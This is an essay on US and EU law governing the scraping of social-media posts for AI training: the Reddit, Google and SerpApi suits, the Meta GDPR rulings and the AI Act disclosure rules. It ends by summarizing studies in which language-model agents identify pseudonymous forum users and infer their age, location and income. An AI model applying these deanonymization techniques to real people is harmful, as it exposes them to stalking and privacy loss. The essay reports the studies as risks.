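The federal court's order sending Reddit's claims against Anthropic back to state court decided only which court will hear the case. Some reports concluded that the court had found Anthropic bound by Reddit's terms, and the order does contain almost exactly those words. But as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, that wording rests on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. The party that wants the federal court has to justify the move, and any doubt counts against it, so Anthropic could lose on this question and still have a good defence.

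Anthropic can also still use Alsup's conflict preemption argument. Conflict preemption is a defence, and a federal defence alone doesn't let a defendant move a case out of state court, so Thompson didn't need to decide whether Reddit's terms obstruct copyright policy. The two rulings are therefore less contradictory than they look, although the state court will have to choose between their general approaches if Anthropic raises the defence.

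On the merits, the contract claim looks like Reddit's strongest. Rijo reports that Anthropic's lawyer agreed at the hearing that the user agreement allows bots on the site but not scraping. The lawyer did not concede that Anthropic had accepted the agreement, and called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain". The outcome may well depend on whether a company accepts terms by sending a crawler to pages it can read without an account.

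The trespass claim looks weaker. California law requires some harm to the computers or to how they work. Reddit alleges more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots, which is fewer than one for every thousand people who use Reddit in a day. X's complaint against Bright Data failed partly because X had not plausibly alleged that scraping impaired its servers.

Reddit bases its privacy claim on its users' interest in having their deletions respected, but the users aren't parties to the case and would receive none of the damages. They might still benefit if a settlement required Anthropic to drop deleted posts.

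Anthropic's obvious answer to a copyright claim would be fair use, but fair use is not a defence to breach of contract. Much therefore depends on whether federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, Reddit's terms. If it does not, a platform can forbid by contract what copyright law allows, at least for people who have accepted the contract.

### From hacking law to locks

Platforms used to sue scrapers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In the hiQ case, the Ninth Circuit decided that the law probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can open without a password.

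The same court narrowed the Act's use again in Amazon v. Perplexity, a dispute over an AI agent that visits Amazon's store for its users. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court found that Perplexity's users, not the company, had "accessed" Amazon's site, and it lifted an early injunction against Perplexity. The ruling helps tools that act on one person's request, but it probably does little for those who collect training data, because their crawlers don't act on such requests.

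Section 1201 gives platforms another way to sue. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. Congress had products such as encrypted DVDs in mind. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and a claimant doesn't need to prove losses of that size. The complaint by Reddit (2025) against SerpApi and Perplexity concerns almost three billion results pages. If each page counted as a separate act, the minimum award would be nearly $600 billion. A court is unlikely to order that, but the sum gives defendants a strong reason to settle.

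Many lawyers think that fair use is no defence to circumventing technical access controls. A company might therefore be free to train on a post and still be liable for how it got the post. Courts disagree about whether circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement to be illegal.

### Why a check on programs may count as a lock

Two judges have now considered SearchGuard, Google's system for telling people from programs. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), when a request comes from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends code that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser supplies this without the person noticing, but a program that sends requests in bulk usually can't, so SearchGuard blocks it. SerpApi allegedly disguised its requests and reused the solution to one of these challenges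 in browsers that had never solved it.

SerpApi argues that something everyone can see isn't locked. The argument has a respectable precedent in a 2004 case about printer cartridges, in which another appeals court said that a lock on a house's back door doesn't control access if the front door has no lock. Anyone with a browser can read a Google results page and copy it by hand.

On 31 July 2026, in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York rejected the argument that a measure doesn't control access if many people can get through it. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* reports that he compared the measure to a door that uses facial recognition to open for residents and stay shut for other visitors. Such a door controls access even though plenty of people walk through it. This fits the statute's wording, under which a measure controls access if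 getting to the work normally requires some information or process. The process can go unnoticed, as when a DVD player unlocks a disc.

The comparison to a facial-recognition door is less convincing about who is kept out, because the door distinguishes residents from strangers, while SearchGuard admits strangers and excludes their software. That software could be a blind person's screen reader or a researcher's script, doing for one person what she might have done by hand. Even under Engelmayer's reading, though, bypassing a bot check is unlawful only if the check protects copyrighted work with the owner's authority.

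### The same lock in two courts

On 20 July 2026, eleven days before Reddit won most of its motion, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's own case over SearchGuard. Google had described its search results as public information arranged by relevance, sometimes with a "Knowledge Panel", a box of facts and pictures that may contain copyrighted content. The judge held that SearchGuard doesn't protect any copyrighted work where the results contain no copyrighted content, and she dismissed that part of the case permanently. For licensed pictures in the panels, Google hadn't shown that the pictures' owners had authorised the use of SearchGuard, but she let it try again.

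The judge rejected parts of SerpApi's defence, agreeing with Google that a plaintiff can sue without owning the copyright and that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. According to Search Engine Journal, she also thought SearchGuard didn't have to be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material. Both judges were therefore willing to treat a check on bots as a possible access control.

Google filed a narrower complaint in August that relied on its licences. PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (2026) describes SerpApi's objection that Google had never shown the court those contracts. SerpApi's *Google Tried Again. We're Moving to Dismiss Their Claims a Second Time* adds that the only works Google named were two photographs of baseball players, Babe Ruth in 1921 and Willie Mays in 1951, and that copyright no longer covers either.

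Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the rest of the complaint on 9 November 2026 (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026), the most recent ruling in either SearchGuard case. Schwartz stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) that she did not rule SerpApi's scraping lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to supply what was missing and said the case would otherwise end for good.

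Reddit did better because its complaint was about posts, and people hold copyright in posts. Engelmayer found it plausible that at least some of the excerpts in Google's results were creative enough for protection. He also found it plausible that the copyright owners had authorised Google's access controls through Reddit, because users license their posts to Reddit, and Reddit's agreement with Google restricts how Google may use them and requires it to guard against unauthorised access. In his view, an owner need only authorise access controls in general, not SearchGuard by name. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that businesses with well-documented licences will be better placed to sue. Reddit's licence deals are therefore useful in court as well as for the fees they bring in.

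It also means that by opening a Reddit account, the nurse helped authorise SearchGuard, a lock on Google's results pages that she has probably never heard of. The statute lets a copyright owner permit someone to bypass a lock on her own work, so in principle she could allow Perplexity to fetch her posts, but Perplexity would have to find her and ask.

Engelmayer accepted several kinds of injury to Reddit itself. Reddit owns tens of thousands of posts and comments that it wrote. It had plausibly lost a licence fee from Perplexity, and scrapers undermined its deletion feature, which lets people talk more freely about addiction or fertility. He found that Perplexity could be liable as well as SerpApi, because Perplexity allegedly set up and ran the searches. Reddit says it published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers repeated the post's contents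 within hours.

He dismissed a claim under another part of section 1201, which covers locks on copying, because SearchGuard controls access to the text but not what people do with it afterwards. He also dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition as preempted. In March, Thompson had treated the bypassing of safeguards as an extra element that saved Reddit's similar unjust enrichment claim against Anthropic, but in July he held that it did not make the claims different in kind from copyright claims. The cases came under different appeals courts and were at different stages, which may partly explain the different outcomes.

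Engelmayer did not find that SerpApi or Perplexity broke the law, as Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* notes. He assumed that Reddit's allegations were true, and the parties can now demand evidence from each other.

Section 1201 also doesn't reach many of the collections that researchers and developers use. Bluesky's firehose has no access control to circumvent. Someone who downloads an old Reddit archive doesn't circumvent one either, even if the person who compiled the archive did. A robots.txt file probably doesn't count as an access control. Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt files, which he compared to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

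### What copyright gives the author

Copyright protects a post as soon as someone writes it, without notice or application, provided the post shows a little creativity. Likes, usernames and comments that say "same" don't qualify. Engelmayer read the rule against protecting short phrases as covering expressions of one to four words, such as names and slogans. The nurse's fourteen words about the vending machine would probably qualify, although other people could report the same event in their own words. Alsup's exclusion of "short comments" leaves some doubt about posts of that length.

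The nurse would then find it very hard to enforce her right. American authors must register a work with the US Copyright Office before they can sue over it. They can claim statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss, only if they registered before the copying began or within three months of publication. The Office accepts up to fifty short online texts in one application, but each must have at least fifty words. Her post is too short, so she would have to register it separately. Without statutory damages she could still claim what she lost, but that would probably be very little, since Reddit itself earns less than a cent per post per year from licences.

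A post's author has the clearest claim to it but almost no reason to go to court. Reddit has the money and motive to sue, but it can't sue for infringement in the author's place because a non-exclusive licence doesn't carry that right, so it has to find some other claim.

### Training and fair use

If an author sued over training, the developer would argue fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. The leading decisions on training all concern text other than social-media posts.

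Alsup decided the best-known of them, Bartz v. Anthropic, in June 2025. He held that training a language model on books was fair use because it used them for a very different purpose, but he did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library out of pirated copies. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Because of the settlement, no higher court will review Alsup's reasoning in that case.

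Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, another suit by book authors, saying the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. In his view, training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the ones it was trained on.

In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries from Thomson Reuters to build a rival search tool, and Ross appealed. Ross's system didn't generate text, so the case is a weaker guide to language models.

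The judges disagree on whether losing the chance to sell training licences counts as harm to the market. Alsup and Chhabria thought it didn't, since counting it would assume that the owner has a right to charge for training. Bibas counted harm to the potential market for training data against Ross. Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI show that a market exists for posts, but the money goes to Reddit, and an author would have trouble showing that she lost a sale.

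Copying most posts seems easier for a developer to defend than copying books. Nobody buys the nurse's complaints, so a model that writes similar ones takes no income from her. The argument that AI output floods the market is much stronger for someone who posts short stories or poems and hopes to sell them. Developers copy posts whole, as they do books, but neither Alsup nor Chhabria treated that as decisive.

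How the developer got the posts could matter more. Alsup distinguished between books that Anthropic bought and books it pirated, but that distinction has no exact equivalent for public pages. A collector that read a page as any visitor would is in a good position. A court might be less sympathetic to one that disguised its programs to get past a block, although visiting a public page in disguise is still quite different from downloading a pirated book.

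The Anthropic settlement is a poor precedent for people who post. It covered only books whose copyright was registered in time, roughly half a million of them at about $3,000 each. A large group of people who write on Reddit or X could bring a similar case, but almost none of them would have registered their copyright.

In early December 2026 the main cases stood as follows.

| Case | Claim | Who sued | Main ruling | Stage |
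|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta v. Bright Data | Contract | Platform | Terms didn't forbid logged-out scraping (January 2024) | Ended; Meta dropped the case |
| X v. Bright Data | Contract and related state claims | Platform | Copyright law preempts claims over copying and selling posts (May 2024) | Original complaint dismissed |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Contract and four other state claims | Platform | Section 301 doesn't preempt the claims (March 2026) | Back in state court, merits undecided |
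| Google v. SerpApi | Section 1201 | Search engine | Dismissed in July and again in November 2026 | Deadline to amend passed on 30 November |
| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | Section 1201 and state claims | Platform | Most section 1201 claims may proceed (July 2026) | Evidence-gathering; SerpApi's antitrust counterclaims filed |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Copyright | Book authors | Training was fair use, the pirated library wasn't (June 2025) | Settled for $1.5 billion |
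| Kadrey v. Meta | Copyright | Book authors | Training was fair use on the evidence presented (June 2025) | Trial court has decided the training claim |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Copyright | Publisher | Copying to build a rival tool wasn't fair use (February 2025) | Ross appealed |

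## Does European law require the author's agreement?

European law usually doesn't require the author's agreement, but it gives her more ways to object than American law, which protects her mainly as a copyright owner. In the EU she also has rights because the post contains information about her, and she can use them without registering anything. The main test case has been Meta, which was due to begin training its models in May 2025 on the public posts of European adults who hadn't objected.

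### Why a public post is still personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identified or identifiable living person, and it has no general exception for information that is already public. The nurse's post about the vending machine is covered because her account identifier can be traced to her. It would probably still be covered in a dataset that replaced the identifier with a number, as long as somebody could reasonably work out who she is.

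The GDPR applies to collectors based in the EU and to some outside it, such as companies that monitor what people in the EU do. It exempts purely personal activities, so someone may save a friend's posts, but publishing a million strangers' posts on Hugging Face is not purely personal. In 2022 the French, Greek and Italian regulators each fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million. It had copied photographs of faces from public web pages, including social media.

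A collector needs one of six legal bases, three of which matter for posts: consent, a task in the public interest (which public universities often claim), and "legitimate interests", the basis most companies use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, says that no basis ranks above another, so a collector with a good claim to legitimate interests doesn't have to try consent first (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, 2024).

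Consent under the GDPR must be specific, and a post's author must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. Accepting Reddit's terms wouldn't qualify as consent to model training. A company that buys posts from Reddit therefore needs its own legal basis for using them, even with a licence.

### Meta's pause and restart

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train on public content from adults' Facebook and Instagram accounts. On 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. The campaign group noyb had already complained to regulators in eleven countries. The DPC also raised concerns, and within days Meta paused its plans, a decision the DPC (2024) welcomed.

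The DPC then asked the EDPB for the opinion that appeared that December. In April 2025 Meta announced a new start date of 27 May. By then, according to the DPC (2025), Meta had given people longer notice and a simpler objection form, removed some identifying details from the data, and added filters to the training data and the model's output. The DPC didn't forbid the training, but it asked Meta to report by October 2025 on how well these measures worked.

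A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction against Meta. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the start date. In urgent cases German courts look at the evidence quickly, and Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than false. The ruling therefore supports Meta less strongly than a full judgment would.

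### Interest, necessity and balance

The EDPB and the Cologne court used the same three-step test. The collector must have a legitimate interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that the interests of the people in the data don't outweigh its own.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated and real. Commercial interests count, and the EDPB gives the example of a chatbot that helps users. Meta described an assistant that would answer questions, help plan holidays and draft text, with some knowledge of regional customs. Almost any AI company could pass this step. A hobbyist might fail it if they released a dataset of Bluesky posts mainly to annoy people who had objected to the previous one.

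Necessity is harder to show. The collector has to use a less intrusive method if one would serve the purpose equally well, and the EDPB tells regulators to look closely at the amount of data. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, the consumer group suggested that Meta use anonymised or artificial text, or only people's conversations with its AI. It also wanted Meta to justify each item of data. The court found no sufficiently reliable alternative. It said courts must not set conditions that nobody could meet, since regulators accept legitimate interests as a basis for training.

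I think the court was generous to Meta. Two months earlier, Meta had launched its assistant in Europe with a model that, by its own account, hadn't trained on EU users' posts. The posts could improve the assistant, but Meta didn't need them to offer one. The court avoided this problem by accepting a narrower purpose, an assistant adapted to regional customs. The more closely a company defines its purpose around the data it holds, the easier it is to show that it needs the data. noyb argued that Meta could ask for consent and still have enough text if only a tenth of its European users agreed, but in noyb's own survey, 7% of users wanted Meta to use their data.

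The last step, the balancing test, depends mainly on what people could reasonably expect and on how much the use affects them. The EDPB says a line in a privacy policy isn't enough to create an expectation. It asks regulators to consider whether the data was public, whether the person had any relationship with the collector, and whether she knows the data is online. It also warns that mass collection may make people feel watched and lead them to say less.

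The Cologne court decided that people should have expected training on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement, but found no such expectation for older posts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, preferred 27 May 2025 as the cutoff. The court also said that AI companies' practice of scraping the web doesn't determine what users may legitimately expect.

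Meta won anyway, including on the older posts. The posts were already visible to everyone and searchable, so the court expected little new harm from exposure. It accepted that models can memorise personal details, but thought a detail that appears only once would probably disappear among the rest. People who disliked the plan could object or make their posts private. The court also counted the EU's declared ambition to lead the world in trustworthy AI in Meta's favour, which seems odd when the products belong to one American company.

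The court's reasoning depends mostly on the objection form, which does nothing for people who appear in someone else's posts. If a colleague writes on Facebook about a nurse's divorce, only the colleague can object to the use of that post. Schools, nurseries and clubs couldn't object at all to the use of their pages. The court acknowledged both gaps, and that photographs of children might get into the data through adults' accounts, but judged the effect on such people to be fairly small.

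The consumer group also argued that mixing Facebook and Instagram data broke the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine people's data across their services. The court rejected this because Meta wasn't linking the same person's Facebook and Instagram accounts. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig refused a parallel injunction because the matter was no longer urgent, and the Hamburg authority gave up on taking its own emergency action, according to Moos (2025).

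Neither Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) nor the Cologne court has fully approved Meta's training. The DPC allowed it to start and said it would keep monitoring it. The court then cited the DPC's decision not to block the training in support of its own view.

### Objecting before and after training

Under the GDPR, people can object when a company uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests. They must give reasons related to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB suggests that AI developers go further and offer an unconditional opt-out before training starts. The court found Meta's objection form simple enough for an average user and considered about six weeks long enough to decide. Users could also remove all their Facebook posts from public view with one setting, but those who post to attract customers or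 readers would lose a lot by doing so.

The Hamburg authority warned Facebook users that an objection made after training stops only later use. Meta told the court that it wouldn't reuse the objectors' posts in future training, and the court thought the posts' influence would then fade. That is plausible if Meta keeps training new models on new data, but it doesn't change models that people have already downloaded, and Meta had released the weights of its Llama models.

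Someone's rights over the model itself depend on whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB says trained models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it about people in the training set, through deliberate extraction or ordinary use, is insignificant. Regulators have to check each model individually.

The EDPB also considers what happens if the training broke the law:

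- If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company runs it, that company should have checked where the data came from, and more carefully if the risks are high.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't taint its later use.

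Under the last rule, a developer could collect data illegally, anonymise the result and keep the product, although regulators could still punish the developer for the collection.

Objecting is much harder when the collector is a stranger. Meta could notify its users in the app and by email, but most people have no idea who has scraped their posts. The GDPR normally requires a collector who gets data from elsewhere to tell the people concerned. There is an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, which the EDPB says collectors may use only when they strictly meet its conditions. Its suggestions for scrapers include:

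- waiting a reasonable time between collecting the data and using it
- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones
- leaving out particularly sensitive websites and any that refuse crawlers, for example through robots.txt
- keeping a list of people who don't want their posts collected, which people can join before collection begins.

The Cologne court thought that scraping would intrude on people much more than Meta's plan, because safeguards like Meta's wouldn't apply. European law therefore makes it easier for a large platform to train on its own users' posts than for a small developer to train on the same posts from outside. Advocates of free use can fairly complain about this, but the difference exists because the platform can contact the people affected.

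### Posts about health, religion and politics

The GDPR has stricter rules for data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Collectors may use such data only under an exception, which legitimate interests doesn't provide and consent provides only if it is explicit. The most important exception for posts covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

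The EU's Court of Justice reads these rules broadly. Data counts as sensitive if someone could infer a sensitive fact from it, whether or not the collector wants to know that fact. If a collector gathers a mixed dataset as a whole and can't separate the items, one sensitive item not covered by an exception makes using the whole dataset unlawful. Every large collection of posts must contain such items, so a literal reading would prohibit most large collections.

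The Cologne court accepted that Meta's data would contain sensitive posts, but decided that people who write about their own illness in a public post have manifestly made that information public, because an average user must know that anyone can read the post and find it through a search engine. The EDPB is more cautious and quotes the Court of Justice's requirement that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear action, to make the information available to the general public. Someone who posts about depression in a public group with forty members may well not have intended that.

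The exception can't apply to what people write about others. For these posts, the Cologne court drew on a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice said that the prohibition applies to a search engine only after the person concerned asks it to remove a result. By analogy, the prohibition would apply to a colleague's post about the nurse's illness only after the nurse asked Meta to leave it out.

This is the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine can remove a link the same day, but the court admitted that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. The nurse would also have to know that the post exists. The court's main reason was practical. It thought Europe could hardly lead in AI if the law made training on large datasets impossible. It couldn't refer the question to the Court of Justice in urgent proceedings, but said it would have to consider doing so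 in a full case.

### Grok and Brazil

X started training Grok on Europeans' posts before settling the matter with the DPC. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court because X was sharing people's posts with Grok by default. X agreed to suspend its use of EU users' posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that commitment permanent. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok and had been open with them about it. The DPC must therefore judge training that has already happened, which it avoided in Meta's case by negotiating beforehand. A finding against X could bring a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

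Brazil's privacy law resembles the GDPR. On 2 July 2024, after Meta had changed its policy there, the country's data protection authority ordered the company to stop using Brazilians' posts for AI training or face a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000). The authority objected that Meta had explained its plans poorly, made it too hard to refuse, and relied on legitimate interests even though the posts would include sensitive data and children's data. Eight weeks later it lifted the order after Meta agreed to notify people, simplify the objection form and leave out under-18s' accounts for the time being. The result was much the same as in Ireland, though the Irish regulator got Meta to pause by raising concerns rather than by issuing a public order and threatening a fine.

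### What researchers may do

The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for research, as long as researchers protect people with measures such as removing names and collecting no more data than they need. It treats research as compatible with the purpose for which someone else first collected the data. Researchers can also skip notifying people individually if that would take disproportionate effort, and can refuse a deletion request that would seriously damage the study. People can still object to the use of their data, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. Using sensitive data for research without consent generally requires a basis in EU or national law, so whether researchers need consent can differ between Italy and Germany.

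These provisions probably give Rinaldi and colleagues a better basis than the Digital Services Act for collecting Italian forum messages. They help less with publishing the messages for anyone to train on, because a company that downloads the files to build a chatbot isn't doing the researchers' study and needs its own legal basis.

### Two copyright exceptions

A collector also has to comply with copyright law. In 2019 the EU created two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the use of computers to analyse text or data for patterns and other information. Both exceptions require lawful access to the material.

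The first exception is for research organisations and cultural institutions, such as libraries, that mine text for scientific research. Authors can't opt out, and a contract, including a platform's terms, can't forbid the mining. In the United States, by contrast, judges disagree about whether terms can forbid what fair use allows. The European exception lets researchers copy the text and store it securely, but not publish it.

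The second exception covers everyone and any purpose, including commercial training, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Reddit and X control the files that crawlers read, so in practice they can opt out more easily than the nurse can. Which signals count as a reservation is still disputed.

A German case shows how broadly courts can apply the research exception. A photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that had copied one of his pictures while building a free dataset of image links and descriptions. Companies then used the dataset to train image generators. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, because building the dataset was a step towards research and LAION published it for free. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. Critics who fear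 that companies will get data through research bodies can reasonably cite this case.

Courts have been stricter about models' output. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the exceptions didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce. Among posts, the ruling probably matters most for widely copied jokes and stories.

### What developers must publish about their training data

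The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. Developers must name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken (smaller companies list fewer). They must also state whether they used data from users of their own services. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary.

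The template's disclosure requirements for social-media posts depend on how the developer got them. If a developer scraped enough posts from a platform, the summary should list the platform's domain name. A company that trains on its own platform has to disclose that in a separate part of the summary. Licensed posts are the hardest to identify, because the template requires much less detail about private deals than about scraped sites. The nurse might learn from a summary that a model trained on text from a platform she uses, but not whether her posts were included. The summary is more useful to regulators, journalists and companies that want to enforce an opt-out.

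### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the AI Act took effect separately in July 2026, but the GDPR part isn't law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027. The two institutions then have to negotiate a common text with the Commission. *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the advocacy site GDPR-OMNIBUS, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament, so the text could still change a lot.

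The Council's version would add an Article 88bis stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies often do so already and that the balancing test would remain, since it is part of that legal basis. People would keep the right to object.

noyb reads the text very differently. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" and says that the law would simply assume that AI companies' interests outweigh people's rights, even for chats and posts from decades ago. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text as both describe it, because a company that relies on legitimate interests still has to weigh them against other people's. But noyb is right that the safeguards the Council mentions already exist, so they would give people nothing in return. A regulator who wanted to stop a company from training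 would also find it harder to argue that the law never meant to allow it.

The Council would allow sensitive data in training sets only if the company had collected it incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and avoid disclosing it to others. This would largely replace the Cologne court's theory that the prohibition applies only after a request, and it would put the duty on the company, which is better placed to find the data than the person described in it.

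The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the existing definition but added a rule that data with the names replaced wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. Someone who downloads Discord messages with the senders' names replaced might try to rely on this rule, but it would be a risky defence when the messages contain names and anyone can search for their text.

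Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany may still support the AI clause, as noyb lists it doing, because its reported complaints were mainly about trade secrets, cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment. On 19 November a coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) published *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), which asks EU lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

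## What a released dataset can do to the people in it

How the Council's proposed rule applies to data with the names replaced depends on whether the recipient can identify anyone in it. Language models have made identifying people much easier, and can also guess facts people never stated. A dataset can harm people even if nobody learns their names, because it keeps posts they have deleted and puts those with the same illness or worry on one list.

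### When the text gives the name away

Collectors usually remove usernames before they publish posts. Many replace each username with a hash, a code computed from the name, so that one person always gets the same code. *Social Media Data Toolkit* (2026) describes software that hashes identifiers from several platforms and blanks out personal details it detects in the text. Yüce and colleagues released Reddit posts about generative AI with the user identifiers hashed.

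Replacing each username with a code, such as a hash, does not hide the text of the posts. Suppose a Reddit dataset lists a nurse as user 48213 and includes her complaint about a vending machine. If she posted the same sentence on Bluesky under her real name, anyone could find her by searching for it. They would then know that she wrote everything else under that code, including a question from two years earlier about whether she could keep working while on antidepressants. She had used a pseudonym on Reddit so that she could ask it. Giving every post its own random code would have kept that question from being linked to her, but researchers could no longer follow one person's posts over time.

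Some teams admit that replacing usernames with random codes offers limited protection. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) released *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, which contains 527 million Reddit posts about race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight and skin tone. They gave each author a random code but kept Reddit's identifier for every post so that researchers could rebuild conversations. Anyone with a Reddit archive can look up those identifiers and recover the usernames, and the team doesn't claim to have prevented this.

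*A Blue Start* (2025), a dataset of who follows whom on Bluesky, replaces account identifiers with numbers and rounds times to the day. The paper concedes that someone could identify every user with enough effort, but argues that downloading the network again would take about as much effort. This defence is fair for Bluesky, where the original data is open to everyone, but weaker for old Reddit posts, which are getting harder to collect.

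### Linking accounts without a shared sentence

Even if the nurse never posted the same sentence twice, an investigator could work out her hospital, home town and hobbies from a few hundred comments. That takes hours, which has protected most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models remove that protection.

Researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and handles, they asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

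In three larger tests, the researchers searched for people in a fixed pool of accounts. The table gives the share of these people they found when the system left out enough uncertain matches that 99% of those it reported were right.

| Test | People sought | Accounts in the pool | Found by language models | Found by an older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
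| Reddit posts about films, matched across forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit comments before and after a year's gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

The older method, which comes from a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix released, needs structured data such as scores or lists. Language models can detect from ordinary prose that two accounts share a job, a town and an opinion about a film. Thousands of people may fit each detail, but very few fit them all, so people who write more are easier to find. In the film test, when 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

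These figures probably overstate the risk to careful people, because someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and two halves of one Reddit account are more alike than a person's main account and a secret one. The main tests assumed that everyone sought was in the pool. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one person in 10,000 was, a simpler version of their system would still find about 9% of the people who were there, with 90% of its matches right.

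Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic had released without names. The interviews resemble long posts. They verified 43 matches, or 3.4%, but the true figure could be higher because nobody outside the company has a list of the interviewees to check against.

To measure success properly, the researchers had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The five best set-ups identified about 48% of them. People with that much about them online are much easier to find than the nurse, who may have no website. But two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a company's refusal to let its chatbot identify people wouldn't stop a determined stalker.

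### Guessing what people never said

A stranger can learn a lot about someone from her posts without finding out who she is. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 guessed Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

"Beyond Memorization" tested nine models on 520 Reddit users and 5,814 of their comments. The researchers spent roughly 112 hours labelling the users' age, sex, education, job, income, relationship status, location and birthplace by hand, looking things up online where necessary. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of labelling by hand. It got 86% of locations right but only 62.5% of incomes.

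The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and scored the models only on traits that the researchers themselves were fairly sure of. The result shows that a model can usually work out what a careful reader could, but it doesn't mean that a model can guess 85% of the facts about any Reddit user.

Guesses like these can also help identify a person by name. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) matched traits inferred from ten users' Reddit activity to LinkedIn profiles. The users were chosen because they had revealed a lot about themselves. An unusual job or language narrowed the search most.

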